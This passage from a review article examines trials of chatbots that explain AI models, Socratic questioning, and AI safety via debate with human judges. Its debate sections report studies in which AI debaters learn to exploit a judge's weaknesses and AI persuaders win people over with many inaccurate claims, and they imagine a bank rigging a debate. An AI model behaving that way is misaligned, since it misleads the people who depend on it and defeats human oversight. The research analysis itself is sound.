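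The way the researchers excluded participants weakens the result. They recruited 200 people and kept 107. Some of those they dropped had justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a feature the researchers had planted in the data that had no effect on the model. Excluding people for failing to learn this could distort a comparison of learning, even though the two groups ended up almost equal in size.

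### Conversation compared with other help

Kruschel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot adds anything when people can already read answers to common questions. All 42 participants saw the bicycle model's forecasts, with charts showing how each feature affected the forecasts. One group could also question a chatbot that ran on a language model and had access to the forecasting model. The other group had written answers on the topics the chatbot was designed to cover, based partly on questions people had asked in a pretest. After 16 practice forecasts with feedback, participants made new forecasts without feedback or help.

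Both groups forecast the number of rentals more accurately than the deliberately weakened model. Their combined average error was 99.31, against the model's 120.56. But chat users did no better than readers, with an average error of 100.73 against 97.87. Chat users correctly answered 50 per cent of the questions about the model's behaviour and readers 47 per cent, where guessing would give 20. Chat users found 34 per cent of the ranges in which the model went badly wrong and readers 31 per cent, where guessing would give 17. None of the differences between chat users and readers was significant.

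The researchers suggest that people may have used the chat too little, that the task may have been too simple to raise many questions, or that the charts may already have made the model clear enough. They also write that a far larger sample would probably not change the result much, because the differences were so small. That is too confident, because the reported statistics for the questions about the model's behaviour are compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 15 from chatting. The trial also had no group without assistance, so it cannot show whether the chat and the written answers both helped or neither did. Feedback during practice alone might have taught people to correct the forecasts.

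Barbu and colleagues compared their heart-disease chatbot with a dashboard that used the same model and the same explanation methods. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds and discarded five submissions that showed signs of AI-written answers or other improper participation. The remaining five people used both interfaces, in varying order, and answered six questions with each.

All five participants correctly reported a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one feature, whichever interface they used. The interfaces differed most clearly when participants had to name the feature that had contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five got this right with the chatbot, which answered only about that patient. With the dashboard, all five named the most important feature for the model as a whole, because the dashboard showed that ranking next to the patient's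 own. The chatbot also led one participant, when asked to describe the predictive model, to name the language model that ran the chat. Someone who confuses the two may judge a diagnosis by how well the chatbot writes.

On a five-point scale, the median participant rated the chatbot two points higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and self-rated understanding, but no higher for trust or willingness to use it in future. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces the same. The researchers interviewed three of the five participants, and all three wanted a single tool that combined the two interfaces. They liked asking questions in their own words, but missed a record of earlier questions and the dashboard's overview. One thought a dashboard looked more professional in a clinic.

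A study of five people can show that a confusion occurs, but not how common it is. Four correct answers out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 28 and 99 per cent. The scores for the chatbot and the dashboard are also not comparable, because the paired questions concerned different patients, and where the chatbot question was about the model, the dashboard question was about the dataset. Participants did not have to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the study does not show whether either interface would have led them to follow a wrong one.

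### What people do with wrong advice

He and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, and the only one to measure reliance on advice. More than three-quarters of their 306 participants had no background in machine learning. Each participant judged ten loan applicants before and after seeing the AI's advice, which was wrong about three of them.

One group got the advice without explanations. The other four could use the same five explanation methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and reruns with changed values. The first of these groups used a dashboard with a tab for each method. The second used a scripted conversation and chose questions with buttons. The third used a version of that conversation that also drew participants' attention to the three features they had named as decisive in their first judgement. The last group typed their questions, and GPT-4 chose the method and wrote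 the reply.

| Explanations | Final decisions correct | Final decisions that matched the advice | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Scripted conversation | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Steered conversation | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
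| Language model | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the AI more and keep their own correct answers less often when it gave wrong advice. The language-model group kept them significantly less often than the dashboard group. These rates rest on few decisions per person, since the AI gave wrong advice only three times and a case counted only if the participant had first answered correctly. The share of correct final decisions did not differ significantly between groups. Only the scripted conversation differed notably from no explanation in how often people switched to correct advice, and that result missed the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

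The paper's tests do not support the claim in its abstract that conversation led to better understanding and more trust than the dashboard. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two button-driven conversations. Of three measures of trust, only how understandable and predictable the AI seemed differed between groups. Ratings on that measure were higher with the dashboard and both button-driven conversations than without explanations, but no higher with those conversations than with the dashboard. The language-model group tended to trust the AI slightly less than the other groups that received explanations, but the difference was not significant.

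To measure understanding objectively, the researchers also asked participants for the three features that had most influenced their decision and compared these with the model's own SHAP ranking. The match was significantly worse in the language-model group than in the other three groups that received explanations. People in the language-model group still went along with the AI in 89 per cent of cases, as often as any other group.

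### How understanding and over-reliance can rise together

Participants whose rankings matched the model's more closely tended to make more correct decisions (a correlation of 0.33) but also to resist wrong advice less (−0.30). One plausible reason is that an explanation of what drove an output does not show whether the output is right. For example, a participant who learns that the model gives great weight to credit history, and starts doing the same, will agree with the model both when credit history is a good guide and when it is misleading.

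Overall accuracy can hide the new mistakes people make when they follow the AI. If a participant first disagrees with the AI about four applicants and is right about two of them, switching on all four corrects two mistakes and creates two new ones, so her accuracy stays the same. Someone who copied the AI's advice every time in this trial would have been right about 70 per cent of applicants, more than the average in any group, but participants had no way of telling which advice to reject.

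The measure may account for part of the correlation. It recorded which features participants used, so people who had adopted the model's criteria would have scored well and also agreed with its decisions, including the wrong ones. Someone who understood the model perfectly but thought it relied on the wrong features would have scored badly.

The results for self-rated understanding were less favourable. People who said the explanations had helped them understand the influential features resisted wrong advice less (−0.29) and were not significantly more accurate. Personality may explain some of this, since people generally inclined to trust automated systems rated their understanding higher and resisted wrong advice less. These are all correlations between individuals. No conversational group understood the model measurably better than the dashboard group, so the trial does not show that conversation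 raised both understanding and over-reliance.

### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | People analysed | Form of conversation | Compared with | Understanding | Trust or reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 120 | Human expert posing as a chatbot | Reading | Correct choices up 15 and 10 points, against +3 and −2 | Trust in heatmaps up about 0.8 of a point, against 0.1 |
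| Mindlin and colleagues, 2024 | 107 | Clickable questions | The same answers in a report | Better predictions of the model's output | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 60 | Two chatbots | Reading | Correct choices up 21 and 8 points, against 2 | Trust in heatmaps up 0.9 and 0.3 of a point, against none |
| He and colleagues, 2025 | 306 | Two button-driven versions and a language model | Dashboard, or advice alone | No gain over the dashboard; worse with the language model | More over-reliance with every interface, most with the language model |
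| Kruschel and colleagues, 2026 | 42 | Language model beside charts | Written answers beside the same charts | 50% against 47%, not significant | None reported |
| Barbu and colleagues, 2026 | 5 | Language model that calls functions | Dashboard with the same methods | Main factor named by 4 of 5, against 0 of 5 | Equal median trust |

The results vary fairly consistently with what the comparison group received. Conversation did better than reading when readers could not ask questions, and clickable questions did better than a report that gave every answer at once. The advantage disappeared when the other group could also go straight to what it wanted, through dashboard tabs or a list of written answers. This suggests that people benefit from getting answers to their own questions, and that conversation is only one way to provide them. Barbu and colleagues' participants are a partial exception,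 because they could open the right chart on the dashboard and still read the wrong ranking. The chatbot helped them by leaving some information out. The trials also differed in their models, tasks and participants, so this explanation is a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested within one experiment.

Results also depend on what a trial measures. Mindlin and colleagues found that participants' predictions improved but their self-rated understanding did not. The five healthcare participants answered several questions equally well with the chatbot and the dashboard, yet rated the chatbot far higher for understanding. The objective tests also measure different things. Choosing the best of three networks requires reading a heatmap, predicting a model's output requires knowing its rules, and naming the features behind one's own loan decision requires neither.

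How much people asked only partly explains the results. In the 2025 heatmap trial, participants asked about nine questions each. Kruschel and colleagues report only modest use of their assistance, which could explain why it made no difference. But the people who talked to GPT-4 about loans sent 1,946 messages, about 32 each, and still matched the model's reasoning worst. Around 40 per cent of those messages were one of five suggested questions. Others were greetings or requests for the chatbot's own opinion of the applicant, so a long conversation may contain few questions about the model.

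Finally, over-reliance can appear only if the AI is sometimes wrong and people can follow it. The heatmap trials gave no advice to follow, and Mindlin and colleagues asked people to predict the model's output whether or not it was correct. Kruschel and colleagues used a faulty model, but they told participants it was imperfect, chose practice cases so that it did badly on half of them, and showed participants its errors as they went along. Those conditions would probably make people wary. The loan trial gave no such training, and its participants followed wrong advice.

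### Whether fluency is to blame

He and colleagues argue that a language model makes explanations sound more plausible, which strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth and leads people to rely on the AI too much. The low figure of 11 per cent in the language-model group fits this argument, but other results from the trial do not.

Most of the over-reliance appeared without any fluent conversation. The share of correct answers that people kept when given wrong advice fell from 57 to 29 per cent with a dashboard, and was 11 per cent with the language model. The comparison that comes closest to testing fluency is between the language model and the scripted conversation, where the share was 23 per cent. The paper reports no significant difference between these two.

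There is also little sign of the proposed chain of causes. If fluency worked by making the explanations more convincing, people should have rated GPT-4's explanations higher. But ratings of completeness, coherence, clarity and usefulness did not differ significantly between the groups, and the people given GPT-4's explanations did not trust the AI more. The researchers did not test for the illusion itself, since people rated their understanding only once, at the end.

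The language-model group differed from the scripted group in more than how well the explanations were written. Its members looked at charts of a feature's general effect about four times each, compared with about 14 in the scripted group, and used SHAP, counterfactuals and reruns more. The researchers attribute this partly to the fixed order of the buttons. SHAP and counterfactuals both start from the AI's decision about one applicant, so relying on them may make that decision look better founded than a view of the whole model would. The language-model group also spent the longest on the task and could ask GPT-4 directly whether an applicant was creditworthy. The researchers added this group as a follow-up outside their preregistered comparison, so its members may have differed too. And if GPT-4 sometimes misread a chart, as a related model did with SHAP values in the loan explainer of Feustel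 and colleagues, participants would have learned wrong reasons from it.

The researchers' broader explanation fits the data better than fluency alone. They describe both dashboards and conversations as persuasive technology, meaning that any interface that gives reasons for advice makes the advice harder to reject. They also point to confirmation bias and people's general readiness to trust machines. In the bicycle trial, by contrast, people who had used a language model still corrected a bad model's forecasts, so fluent help does not always lead to deference.

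To isolate the effect of fluency, a trial would have to give two groups equally accurate explanations that differ only in wording, and include enough wrong advice to reveal over-reliance. Feustel and colleagues came close to this design when they compared templates with generated text, but they collected only ratings, not decisions.

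## What Socratic questioning and debate can and cannot teach

In most of the trials so far, the person asked questions and the system answered. The Socratic method reverses these roles, so the system asks questions and the person works out the answers. In a debate, two systems argue for opposing answers and the person decides which is right. Advocates hope people can use either method to reach the truth without taking anyone's word for it.

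### Refutation and guided discovery

Plato's *Meno*, written around 385 BC, shows the two parts of the Socratic method. Meno, a young aristocrat, is sure he knows what virtue is and defines it as the ability to rule over others. Socrates gets him to agree that a definition must cover every case of virtue, including the virtue of children and slaves, who rule nobody, and must exclude everything else, including unjust rule. These points contradict Meno's definition. Drawing a contradiction from a person's own beliefs in this way is called refutation. Socrates defeats three definitions by this method, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno*, and Meno compares him to a stingray that numbs its victims.

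After the refutation, Meno knows only that he was wrong. In the second part of the method, guided discovery, the questioner leads someone in small steps to an answer that follows from what they already believe. Socrates demonstrates it with an uneducated slave of Meno's.

### The doubled square

Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet and an area of 4 square feet. He asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The slave answers 4 feet, but that square has an area of 16, not 8. He then tries 3 feet, which gives 9, and admits that he does not know.

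Socrates draws a square with sides of 4 feet, made up of four copies of the original, and adds a diagonal across each copy. The four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its copy into halves with an area of 2, and the tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is 8. The side the slave was looking for is the diagonal of the original square, √8 or about 2.83 feet.

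The refutations in this lesson are convincing because the slave can check each wrong answer by counting squares. It is less clear that he discovers the right answer himself, since Socrates draws the diagonal and the slave only has to count the half-squares.

Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011), in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, asked modern educated adults and adolescents the dialogue's 50 questions, which required only simple addition or multiplication. Where the slave had made a mistake, the vast majority of participants made the same one, although they could have given any number. The researchers conclude that the dialogue draws on intuitions people have shared for more than 24 centuries. The wording of the questions may also have steered people towards the same mistakes.

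The researchers then asked participants to double a square of a different size. Almost half could not do it, even though they had followed every step of the lesson and the diagonal works for any square. Agreeing with each step is therefore poor evidence of understanding. A loan applicant could likewise follow a dialogue about her own refusal and still fail a simulation test on the next applicant. The failure rate does not show that questioning teaches worse than telling, because some people who are told the rule would also fail to apply it.

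### What questions leave out

A contradiction shows that at least one belief is false, but not which one. Suppose the applicant believes that features with negative shares need raising, that her debt has a negative share, and that more debt would hurt her chances. A questioner can easily show that these three beliefs conflict. The applicant can confirm the second from the chart, so she has to give up either her rule about negative shares or her common sense about debt. Her common sense is right here, but it would have misled her about the bicycle model of Kruschel and colleagues, which had learned that strong wind raises demand.

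*Certain Aspects of the Limits of Socratic Dialogue in Moral Education* (Zelinová and Bizoň, 2024) similarly notes that refutation alone gives pupils no positive knowledge. The test of the Explanation Navigator suggests that this matters, since people learned more when the chatbot stated a chart's limits and then presented another chart that did answer the question. This is only indirect evidence about refutation, because the chatbot stated the limits outright instead of drawing them out with questions.

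A second limit is that questions cannot supply facts about a model. The slave could find everything he needed in the drawing or work it out by arithmetic, but the applicant has no such way to discover that the model treats all debts above 15,000 euros alike. That threshold is a result of training, and with other data it might have been 10,000. Zelinová and Bizoň observe that Socratic dialogue relies on what pupils already know. Questions can help the applicant see from an attribution that her debt counted for more than her income, since −0.25 is larger in size than +0.15, but they cannot produce the attribution itself.

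Meno raises a more general difficulty when he asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, or recognise it on finding it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma, now known as Meno's paradox: people have no need to look for what they know, and cannot look for what they do not know. He answers that there are states between knowledge and ignorance. In particular, he suggests that the soul learned things in earlier lives and can remember them. Zelinová and Bizoň think that anyone who rejects this doctrine has no suitable answer to the paradox.

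The geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno* suggests that people can look for something unknown if they have a description to test candidates against. The slave did not know the length of the side, but he knew that the square had to have an area of 8, and he could count. This was enough for him to reject sides of 4 and 3 and accept the diagonal of the original square.

The paradox is harder to escape when someone cannot even describe what they don't know. In the first heatmap trial of Zhang and colleagues, people could ask what a deep learning model was because they had come across the term. An applicant who does not suspect that an attribution compares her with a reference group has no reason to ask who is in that group. A knowledgeable questioner could ask her, "Compared with whom?", but that would supply the idea she was missing. No questioner can do this when a model relies on a regularity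 that nobody has a word for.

The questioner can also steer the other person's answers. Zelinová and Bizoň describe a "Meno model" of teaching, in which the teacher knows in advance which questions will lead pupils to the right answer. The same technique works if the teacher is mistaken or wants pupils to believe something false. A bank's chatbot could ask the applicant whether lenders should be careful with people who owe a lot, and then whether she owes more than most. After answering yes to both, she might conclude that she was refused because of her debt, even if the model had refused her because of her short credit history. She might be less inclined to doubt this conclusion because she reached it herself.

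### Questions that send people to the system

The best reply to these objections is that a question can prompt someone to run a test. Suppose the chatbot asks the applicant what score she would expect with a debt of 16,000 euros instead of 20,000. She guesses 0.42, then reruns the model with the lower debt and finds that the score is still 0.35. She learns from the rerun, not from the question itself, that this reduction in debt doesn't change her score.

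Testing her predictions against the model also weakens the other objections. The contradiction is now between her prediction and the model's output, so she knows her prediction was wrong. If a chatbot tries to mislead her, she can compare its claims with results she sees for herself. And seeing the score stay the same may lead her to think of a threshold, which she might never have thought to ask about.

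She cannot tell from the test why her prediction was wrong. She may have assumed that debt matters, that less debt is better and that the score rises steadily as debt falls. Another run, with a debt of 12,000 euros, returns 0.51. This supports the first two assumptions and leaves the third as the mistake. But a questioner can still lead her by choosing which tests she runs. A chatbot that suggested only debts above 15,000 euros could have convinced her that debt made no difference.

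A little evidence suggests that such tests help. In the trial by Mindlin and colleagues, the participants who improved most had asked more often about changing a single feature. But they chose those questions themselves, so the result does not show that a chatbot could produce the same gain by asking people to make predictions.

### Debate and the disputed sum

One safeguard against leading questions is an opponent with a reason to object. In *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too difficult for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Neither has to lie, and both may give the same answer.

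The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The researchers say that whether this holds in a particular setting has to be found out by experiment. An imaginary dispute over eight numbers shows why it might:

14, 3, 27, 8, 19, 6, 31, 12

Eight numbers add up to 120. System A claims that they add up to 130, and system B objects. The judge can do small additions but has time to look at only one of the numbers. At each step, A has to split its claim in half, and B says which half is false.

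| Step | A's claim | A's two halves | B disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All eight numbers add up to 130 | 52 and 78 | The last four numbers |
| 2 | The last four add up to 78 | 25 and 53 | The last two numbers |
| 3 | The last two add up to 53 | 31 and 22 | The eighth number |

The judge looks at the eighth number, sees 12 instead of 22, and decides against A. If a total is false and its two parts add up to it, at least one part must also be false. A can choose where to put the error but cannot remove it. If A had given the correct total and split it correctly, B would have had no false half to point to. Because each step halves the list, eight numbers take three steps and a million take 20. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure for a much harder problem, counting the primes below some enormous limit.

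"AI Safety via Debate" states its general claim in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. If one system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two systems debate perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

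In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is yes if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

where *H* is the judge and the *x*'s are the statements. This means that the first debater can make a statement such that, whatever the second replies, the first has a further statement, and so on until the judge decides in the first debater's favour. A later theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), calculates how much of the debate the judge has to read. For a class of problems closely related to PSPACE, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of bits.

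### A verdict is not an explanation

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because real debaters are not perfect and real judges make mistakes. If B had disputed the first four numbers, which A had added correctly, the judge would have found no error. The procedure therefore needs an opponent that can find the lie. It also needs evidence the judge can check. The researchers point out that a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

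Even a debate that works may teach the judge very little. After the dispute over the sum, she knows that A was wrong and that the eighth number is 12. She has not seen the other seven numbers, so she can't say which is the largest.

Debate offers a partial way around Meno's paradox, because a judge can sometimes check a step without understanding the terms in it. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of mathematics. If the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, then the free functor is unique too. Someone who has never heard of a functor can see that this follows. But the researchers expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on such judgments, and they note that people often reason with concepts that nobody has formalised.

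This method would suit some disputes about the applicant's loan better than others. Her debt's share of −0.25 is the average of six changes in her score, one for each order of the three features. A system that misstated the average would have to misstate at least one of the six changes, and computing that change would settle the dispute. A dispute over whether the bank should have lent to her cannot be narrowed to one figure.

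### Trials with human judges

Early trials were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one written argument for each of two answers to a question about a story, and this did not make them more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added counter-arguments. Professional writers earned bonuses when judges chose the answer they had argued for, and the judges could look at the story for a limited time. Judges got 74.8 per cent of questions right without arguments, 72.8 per cent with arguments and 72.2 per cent with counter-arguments as well. The differences were not significant.

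Two years later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit from debate. The study used questions from the same collection, but the judges never saw the stories, and the debaters were language models that had read them. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Judges got 60 per cent of questions right without help and 88 per cent after a debate. They got 78 per cent right with a single adviser, a language model that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

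The rise from 60 to 88 per cent overstates what debate contributes, because judges who had not seen any of the story were bound to gain from reading quotations. The ten-point advantage over the single adviser better measures how much an opponent adds. Khan and colleagues also let some judges question the debaters between rounds, but these judges were no more accurate than those who only read a transcript. The researchers doubt that debate would work without verified quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it.

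People often come to a real dispute with an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims about the disease. They could question the language models that debated or advised them, and the models could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after conversations with a single adviser that was equally likely to argue for either side.

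Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with debate than with the adviser. About half of this gap came from the harm the adviser did. These judges changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of sessions with an adviser and 9 per cent of debates. Sceptics also did better with debate (69.0 against 64.3 per cent), but this difference was not significant.

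The most recent trial used stronger debaters and gave judges less to check. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited people without expertise in ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant saw only one debate or talked to one adviser. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, not a significant change.

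These two groups started ten points apart, which weakens the comparison. There were only two possible answers, so people in the debate group could have raised their accuracy from 41 to 50 per cent by ignoring the debate and guessing. That would account for about half of their gain.

| Trial | What judges could go by | Accuracy without or before help | After debate | With a single adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
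| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, two turns | Excerpts and a limited look at the story | 74.8% | 72.2% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Citations of reference sources | 63.2% (debate), 61.4% (adviser) | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Arguments alone | 41.3% (debate), 51.3% (adviser) | 57.6% | 48.8% |

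In all three trials that compared debate with a single adviser, people were more accurate after a debate. Debate helped most clearly when judges could trust the quotations and had no other access to the facts. When judges could look at the story themselves, the arguments did not make them more accurate. This fits the theory that debate works by narrowing a dispute to something the judge can check. But the trials also differed in many other ways, including the skill of the debaters and the difficulty of the questions.

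Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they learned from a debate to a related claim. Another group saw a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related claims, because this group scored about the same as people asked about the debated claim itself. But the true difference between the groups could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so it is still unclear whether debate does any better than the *Meno* lesson at teaching people something they can apply to a new case.

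None of these four trials involved judging claims about how an AI model works. They show that debate can help people choose between two answers, but they did not test whether judges could then predict what a model would do.

### When the better persuader is wrong

Debate depends on judges responding more to good arguments than to persuasive ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. In its experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the proposals and researched them in advance. AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than these debaters.

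The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

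People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. An applicant who feels she has learned a lot from a fluent system may therefore have learned things that are untrue.

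The persuaders in this study had no opponent, and policy proposals have no agreed right answer, so the study is closer to a test of a single adviser than of debate. It suggests that people will not catch false claims on their own, so an opponent has to expose them. The rules determine whether that is enough. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per turn and Carro and colleagues to 100, which left little room to win by making many claims. Without a limit, one side could make 37 claims, and the other would have to choose which to answer. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, exposing one false claim should be enough to win, but they acknowledge that judges may find this rule unnatural and remain impressed by the other claims.

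Persuasiveness need not make judges less accurate if both sides have it. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments for their debaters, AI judges became more accurate, because the debaters with the right answer benefited more. With a single adviser, the same selection made AI judges less accurate. Training debaters to win may be riskier than selecting among their arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which also used an AI judge, concludes that debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrict them. Nobody has yet shown how well human judges would do with debaters trained to win.

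A bank that offered its applicants a debate would control both debaters. It could train one to defend refusals skilfully and leave the other to raise weak objections. An applicant who knew nothing about the model would struggle to tell that the better argument was missing.

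## Chatbots that question people about an AI's output

An AI system that finds a flaw in a claim can state it, or can instead ask a question that prompts the person to look for it. Several research groups have built tools that ask, hoping to avoid the over-reliance that He and colleagues found when an AI gave people advice with explanations. These tools ask about a specific item, such as an argument, a draft essay or a piece of advice, and the person can often answer from what is on the screen.

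### One flawed argument, handled twice

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, reproduces an argument from an early experiment. The argument is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was eventually repealed.

The system in the experiment asked whether the failure of one British bill means that other government actions must fail too. A system that explains its verdicts might instead reply, "This argument is invalid. What happened to one bill does not show what other laws could achieve."

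Both replies require the same analysis. The system has to identify the conclusion, which is about all government action, and the reason, which is about one bill, and notice that the reason is too narrow to support the conclusion. The explanation includes the verdict "invalid", which the reader can accept without following the reasoning. The question omits it, so the reader has to take the last step herself and compare one bill with everything a government might do.

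The question is still not neutral. "Does it follow?" invites the answer no, especially when the person knows that the system is looking for flaws. It also draws her attention to one step of the argument and away from the rest. In this example the reason is false as well as too narrow, because Britain's Equality Act 2010 is still in force. The question assumes that the bill failed, so a reader could answer it correctly and still believe that Britain had repealed the law.

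### Questions compared with explanations

The argument about the Equality Bill comes from *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in which 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some people got questions from the AI, some got causal explanations, in which the AI gave its verdict and the reason for it, and some got no feedback. People recognised flawed statements more accurately with questions than with explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, gives the number of participants as 210 and reports that people said they were keener to verify the information in other sources after being asked questions, though they may not do so.

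The AI that gave explanations was always correct, so anyone who copied its verdicts would have judged every statement correctly. This gave explanations an advantage they would lack in practice, yet people still did better with questions. But because the AI was never wrong, the experiment does not show whether questions protect people from bad advice.

The researchers claim an improvement only for flawed statements. A person can catch more flaws by reasoning better or by becoming more suspicious. Someone who called every statement flawed would catch all the flawed ones but misjudge all the valid ones. Questions of the form "does it follow?" could make people more suspicious, so a gain on flawed statements is convincing evidence of better reasoning only if accuracy on valid statements does not fall.

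The study also appeared in April 2023, before most of today's chatbots, and its feedback was a single question. A current language model can write a question about any text, read the person's answer and ask another. Later tools use this ability, though asking more questions also gives the system more chances to ask about the wrong thing.

### Making people answer first

A system can also delay its answer without asking anything about the reasoning. Designs that make people think before they can rely on an AI's answer are called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people making decisions about healthier food. One design had people make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they asked for it.

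People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a bank or hospital that adopted such a design might give the least help to the people least inclined to check its advice. Hugenroth, Danry and Maes (2026) likewise note in *Critical Inker* that people often describe such designs as harder to use and less appealing.

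People may not defend an answer even after committing to it. In the loan trial by He and colleagues, participants judged each applicant before seeing the AI's advice, yet those who talked to a language model usually gave up their correct answers when the advice was wrong. The trial had no group that saw the advice immediately, so participants might have done even worse without that first step. Still, the result suggests that an interface can undo the benefit of an independent first judgement if it then presents a persuasive case for the opposite answer.

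A newer approach builds the conversation on the person's first answer. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) proposes a system that analyses the reasons someone gives for a decision and encourages them to reflect on those reasons. If a loan officer rejected an applicant because of her debt, the system would encourage the officer to examine that reason, whereas an ordinary AI adviser would give its own reasons.

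### Socratic writing assistants

Most of the recent chatbots that question people help them with their own writing. Critical Inker, built by Hugenroth and colleagues, analyzes an essay only when the writer asks. A language model lists the essay's claims and the reasons given for them. For each reason, it then judges whether the claim would follow if the reason were true, so a false statement can pass the check.

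The tool can present the results by marking the logical errors in red and explaining them, or through a chatbot that asks about one weak link at a time without revealing the error. For example, the chatbot might ask how a given reason supports the claim. Once the writer has described the problem herself, the chatbot adds a comment to the text to remind her what she wanted to change.

Only seven people took part in the published pilot, three using the version with marked errors and four using the chatbot. One chatbot user said it had let her think for herself. Another complained that it asked about something the next sentences already answered, but said arguing with it had still encouraged them to develop the point. Users of the marked version praised its clarity, although one found it complex. These comments are useful to the designers, but they don't establish which version teaches people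 more.

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports classroom tests of a similar chatbot, MAIKE. MAIKE analyses an essay, writes eight critical questions about its weaknesses and selects one to ask first. In the researchers' constructed example, a student writes that getting the right answer means we have learned something. MAIKE asks how a right answer shows that. The student replies that it might only show copying, and MAIKE asks what would show that she had learned something. The student suggests explaining why the answer works and solving a similar problem without AI. When she chooses to move from "Think" mode to "Write" mode, MAIKE asks how she will revise her claim. Its instructions forbid it to supply arguments or wording.

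In the trial, 65 students at four Swiss schools each wrote an essay alone about whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with MAIKE or with a simpler chatbot. The simpler chatbot ran on the same language model, had the same two modes and was also told not to supply answers, but it did not analyse the essay or prepare questions. The researchers left out three students who had barely attempted the task.

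| Result | MAIKE (30 students) | Simpler chatbot (32 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages in which students discussed ideas | 56% | 44% |
| Students whose overall essay score rose | 40% | 41% |
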